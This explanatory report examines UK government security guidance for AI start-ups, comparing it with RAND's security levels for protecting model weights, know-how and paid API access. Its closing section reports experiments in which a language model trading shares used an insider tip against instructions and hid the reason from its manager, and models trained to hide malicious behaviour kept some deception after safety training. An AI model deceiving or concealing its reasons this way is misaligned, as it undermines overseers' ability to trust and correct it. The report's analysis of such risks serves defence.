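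Innovate UK gives no figure for completed reviews. The 500 and 1,000 figures refer to places, and it is unclear how many companies took a place, finished the process or came from the AI sector.

### Do companies follow the advice?

The figures that come closest to showing whether companies follow the guidance were published with the 2025 launch. The UK government cited NPSA data that 39% of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure, and that 55% do not screen new staff before employing them. It did not give the sample size, date or question wording, or say whether "companies" meant technology start-ups or British businesses in general. The 39% also excludes companies with no measures.

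The screening figure is hard to take literally. The NPSA's list of checks includes the right to work, which British employers routinely confirm because they can be fined for hiring someone without it. The companies in the 55% probably took screening to mean something more, such as a criminal records check. The figures do suggest that many companies do little, but they can't show whether Secure Innovation has changed that, because the government has published no earlier or later figures to compare.

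The pilot's results look much better. In feedback, 98% of participants said they now knew enough to identify the threats to their business, and 98% committed to further action. Business West's *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme for UK Tech Startups Launched* adds that 89% considered the £500 good value. However, the government's press release quotes the security minister, Dan Jarvis, as saying that 98% of businesses report a *lack* of knowledge to identify threats, and it gives no separate source for that figure. He may have been citing another survey, but it looks more like the pilot result reversed.

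Individual companies have also praised the reviews, mostly in articles published by Business West, which helps deliver the scheme. In its *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, participants describe threats they had not considered, and some had applied because customers and investors expected better security. The most detailed account, in its *Why Every Business Should Consider a Secure Innovation Security Review*, is of Intanify, a company that helps clients manage intangible assets and already had strong cyber protection. After its review, Intanify introduced VPNs for remote work, a more detailed risk register and monthly security reviews, and it began to take state-backed threats seriously.

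This is evidence that one company acted on the advice. The commercial claims are less well supported. Business West says the reviewer's report gave Intanify the credibility to win a large US law firm as a client, which gave it access to more than 100 new customers. Intanify's co-founder, Viet Lee, says only that the report sped up "the onboarding process by a few weeks at least". In the same article, Business West describes the scheme as open to all businesses, including retailers and creative agencies, which contradicts Innovate UK's eligibility rules.

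Praise of this kind can show that participants found the reviewers competent and learned something, but not how companies in general behave, because these companies applied, paid £500 and agreed in advance to put resources into security. Participants may also learn about a threat and promise to act, but then not do so. The six-month follow-up could show whether they acted, since reviewers return to see what has improved, and Innovate UK says the scheme's data will help its funders assess changes in behaviour. Publishing the percentage of recommendations carried out after six months, and the number of companies it covers, would be far more informative than the satisfaction scores.

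The evidence on Cyber Essentials comes closer to measuring outcomes. In a parliamentary answer, Narayan (2025), then a technology minister, cited insurance data indicating that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference must come from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate, and Narayan acknowledged that the government did not know whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous year. Insurers record claims, but thefts of source code may go unnoticed, so even a good evaluation of the Security Reviews would probably have to count the precautions companies took rather than the thefts they prevented.

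## Does the guidance cover what is distinctive about AI companies?

The guidance only partly covers what is distinctive about AI companies. Secure Innovation helps an AI company with the risks it shares with other start-ups, such as weak passwords, dishonest recruits and unknown investors, but it offers much less on protecting the model itself. The NPSA refers developers to a separate government code on cyber security for that, and this code leaves out staff vetting, travel and investment. A company that followed both would probably still fall well short of what specialists think it takes to stop a determined state.

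### The NPSA's page on AI

The NPSA publishes advice specifically about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* (2025). It last updated the page on 17 June 2025, and that version was still online in April 2026. Most of the page is for organisations that use AI, and it begins with the security tasks AI can help with. Software can learn what normal activity on a company's network looks like and flag anything unusual, which may reveal an insider. Other tools check job applicants' backgrounds, transcribe interviews, draft security policies and manage visitors. The NPSA wants employers to use screening tools to supplement its existing advice on checking staff, not replace it.

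It also warns that a security team relying on these tools may lose the skills it would need if they failed, and that the people who check the tools' output may stop looking closely. The NPSA recommends tested plans for such failures and a governance board with security, technical and legal expertise. It adds that harmless records can become sensitive once an organisation gathers them into one dataset, which is relevant to AI developers because they assemble very large datasets for training.

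The rest of the page deals with adversaries who use AI and with careless use by staff. A dishonest applicant can use generative AI to write a convincing CV, forge supporting documents and get answers almost in real time during a remote interview. The NPSA says properly applied screening "will detect fraudulent applications", but it cites no evidence. The claim is too confident, because checks on identity and references can expose an invented person but are much less likely to expose a real, qualified engineer who is secretly working for someone else.

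An adversary can also use a language model to infer sensitive information from scattered public sources. For example, a job advertisement, a conference talk and a planning application might together reveal where a company trains its models and on what scale. The NPSA advises organisations to consider what facts reveal in combination before publishing them. It also warns about "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without their organisation's knowledge. An engineer who pastes source code into an outside chatbot gives a critical asset to another company, even if they mean no harm.

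The page has little guidance for companies that build AI. The NPSA notes that insider risk matters because people need access to an AI system throughout its life, to develop, configure and eventually retire it. It doesn't discuss how many of a developer's staff should have access to the weights, or which ones. It refers readers to the government's code for guidance on secure development.

### What the code asks of developers

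The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements are not legally binding.

Several of the requirements would make theft harder. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets and control access to models, data and training systems. They must develop their systems in a separate environment, where each person or program has only the access it needs. If training data or model weights could be confidential, they must put "proportionate protections" in place.

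Many developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Those developers must apply controls against attacks through the API. The code gives the example of limiting the rate of requests, which makes the model harder to reverse engineer. Developers should also check that the model's outputs don't let users work out non-public details of the model or its training data.

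Other requirements deal with tampering. An attacker might plant malicious examples in public data that a developer later uses for training, so developers must record where that data came from. They must also release digital fingerprints of the model components they share, so that recipients can check that nobody has altered the components.

The code does not define how much protection is "proportionate" for weights. DSIT commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. He works through four scenarios, including a company that sells API access to a new large language model, and lists model theft among the threats. But he leaves it to standards bodies to decide how to verify that a company complies.

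The European standards organisation ETSI has since adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has the same 13 principles as the British code. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. A companion specification explains how to assess an AI system against it. This gives the British code more weight, since a customer can ask a supplier to meet a recognised standard. But the standard covers cyber security, so a developer has to look elsewhere for advice on vetting a new researcher or an overseas fund.

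### RAND's security levels

The most useful public yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND (2024) set out what is needed to stop attackers stealing the weights of the most advanced models. It defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker, based on interviews with more than 30 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better.

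| Level | Attacker it should stop, with resources for one operation | Examples of measures for weights | Examples of added measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Second proof of identity at login; regular updates | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
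| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Software that makes weights hard to copy out; an insider-threat programme | Screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A state agency using 100 people for a year and up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors | Strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places |
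| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network | Security-cleared staff; living quarters on site |

Each level includes the ones below it. Both reports describe what a given degree of protection would require and leave each company to decide how much it needs. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. In 2024, some thought level 3 was enough protection against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered level 5 unachievable at the time.

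### Weights, know-how and paid access

An AI developer has three things to protect that an ordinary start-up lacks. The first is the model's weights. Someone who steals them needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's structure to run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

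A founder who follows Secure Innovation would list the weights as a critical asset, limit who can access them and require a second proof of identity. These are good measures, but they do little to stop someone with legitimate access from copying the weights. At RAND's level 3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

The booklet's advice to keep a separate backup also carries a risk, because a backup gives attackers a second set of weights to steal. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough protection, so the backup needs the same security as the original.

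Small companies have a further disadvantage because a start-up's specialised model may fit on a memory stick. RAND was considering models whose weights take up terabytes, and it counted their size as a help to the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice.

The second asset is knowledge of how to train a good model, much of which is in researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply a stolen technique to every later model. The best ideas may also be quick to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard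 phone call.

The NPSA's expertise is more relevant here than the code is. The workshop participants ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and friendly conversations that draw out secrets, as the most serious threat. Secure Innovation addresses this threat with advice on screening, staff training, blame-free reporting and changes in staff behaviour. RAND introduces several of these measures only at level 3.

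RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing up research so that few people know all of it. The booklet has a simple form of this in its rule that only people who need an asset should have access to it. At RAND's level 3, a company formally defines its compartments and lists who may enter each one, and at level 4 it separates them with encryption.

A start-up of 20 people can't do much of that, because nearly everyone needs to know nearly everything. It may even have too few people who know enough. The invented Leeds company planned to write notes on retraining, which would protect it if an engineer left but would also put its most valuable knowledge into a document that someone could steal.

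The third is paid access, where Secure Innovation helps least. Someone who wants to distil a model can become a customer, as the six Chinese companies accused in September 2026 allegedly did. The booklet's advice on checking partners and writing contracts is useful when a developer negotiates with a few large clients, but the developer can't investigate thousands of people who sign up online.

The code's controls on API use are more relevant, and RAND's level 3 includes a limit on the number of requests from one set of login details. But a distiller could open many accounts and stay under the limit on each, and a very low limit would drive away honest customers. RAND's experts disagreed about a related measure, limiting the output of any system with access to the weights. Some thought it very effective and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A company's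 exposure to distillation also depends on its business. A company that supplies fault-finding software to three electricity networks knows who its users are, and would notice if one of them started sending millions of strange requests.

### How high does the basic advice reach?

Neither RAND report rates Secure Innovation, so its level can only be inferred by comparing its measures with RAND's lists. A start-up that did everything in the booklet would plausibly reach level 1 and part of level 2. Reaching all of level 2 also requires qualified security staff who are always available, mandatory outside testing and a programme for outsiders to report flaws, which is a lot for a small company. A Security Review gives the company an outside opinion, but the reviewer doesn't try to break in. Following the code as well would fill some of the technical gaps.

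Secure Innovation includes some measures from higher up the scale, such as screening staff and vetting investors. These are worth having, but they don't raise a company's overall security level, because RAND found that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company could vet every investor and still have its weights stolen through an outdated server.

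The campaign warns founders about foreign states, but its advice would reliably stop only much weaker attackers. The advice can still help against states, because they also use simple methods. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and staff who fall for a trick. MI5's published cases include false job offers and a paid invitation to give a talk. Basic precautions make such methods less likely to work, and a state then has to decide whether the company is worth a more expensive operation. Most start-ups probably aren't, but the developer of a leading model may well be.

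The NPSA can reasonably reply that Secure Innovation is a first step for small firms. Similarly, RAND generally recommends that a company put one security level properly in place before spending heavily on the next.

Large developers may also get private advice from the NPSA, and there are good reasons not to publish details of how a company guards its weights. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. In the UK, the NPSA would be the obvious source of that help for buildings and staff. Outsiders can't easily check whether it already provides this help, because the NPSA is exempt from freedom of information law. Public statements do confirm that the government works with leading developers on testing. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers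 and the US government. But those evaluations concern the models and provide little information about the security of a developer's offices or staff.

Neither reply helps a mid-sized developer. A company with 300 employees and a valuable model is too big for a Security Review and may be too small to get much of the NPSA's time. Its best option is probably to use the code together with RAND's lists, which are free to read.

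### AI systems as insiders

Personnel security may also apply to the AI systems a company uses, some of which now have access that only employees used to have, for instance to source code or internal documents. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, who works on protective security at Coventry University, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute propose that organisations use ideas from personnel security to manage the resulting risk. They define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could do harm, and argue that the definition also works for an AI system if "entity" replaces "person".

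Personnel security, in their account, is meant to ensure that those with access are trustworthy and stay that way. For an AI system, this might mean testing it before giving it access, limiting that access to what the task requires, and monitoring the system afterwards.

Martin and Mercer's evidence comes largely from experiments. In one, a language model acting as a share trader used an insider tip despite being told that the company disapproved of insider trading, then hid the reason from its manager. In another, researchers trained models to hide malicious behaviour, and later safety training did not remove all of the deception. Martin and Mercer caution that neither result requires a human-like intention to deceive. They also admit that much of personnel security rests on custom and has little evidence behind it.

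The comparison is limited because an AI system has no debts, loyalties or career for a vetting officer to examine. However, an outsider can subvert an AI system, for example with hidden instructions or corrupted training data, so an organisation has reason to supervise it whether or not it can "intend" anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more ordinary risk for AI developers, in which an internal coding assistant reveals confidential research to an employee who isn't authorised to see it. At level 4, they rule out coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

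The NPSA's definition of an insider covers only people. Martin and Mercer record that the NPSA broadened it in 2023. An insider had been a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access, and is now anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. The NPSA now calls the dangerous minority of insiders "insider threats". On its AI page, it does recognise that more autonomous systems may need closer human monitoring.

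Other agencies have published more on the subject. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the US cyber security agency, CISA, revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026 with AI agents in mind. In May, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries had issued joint guidance on AI agents, with the NCSC as the British author. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* summarises their advice, which was not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks.

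The NCSC also has a leading part in the government's October 2026 measures on AI risk. It announced them jointly with the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider work. The NPSA was not among the four bodies that announced them, which is unsurprising because the measures mostly concern harm that AI might cause, and within MI5 that is a matter for the new AI Threat Assessment Centre. However, as one of the measures, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on a plan for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The NPSA's experience with human insiders would be relevant to that plan if officials come to treat such agents as a kind of insider.
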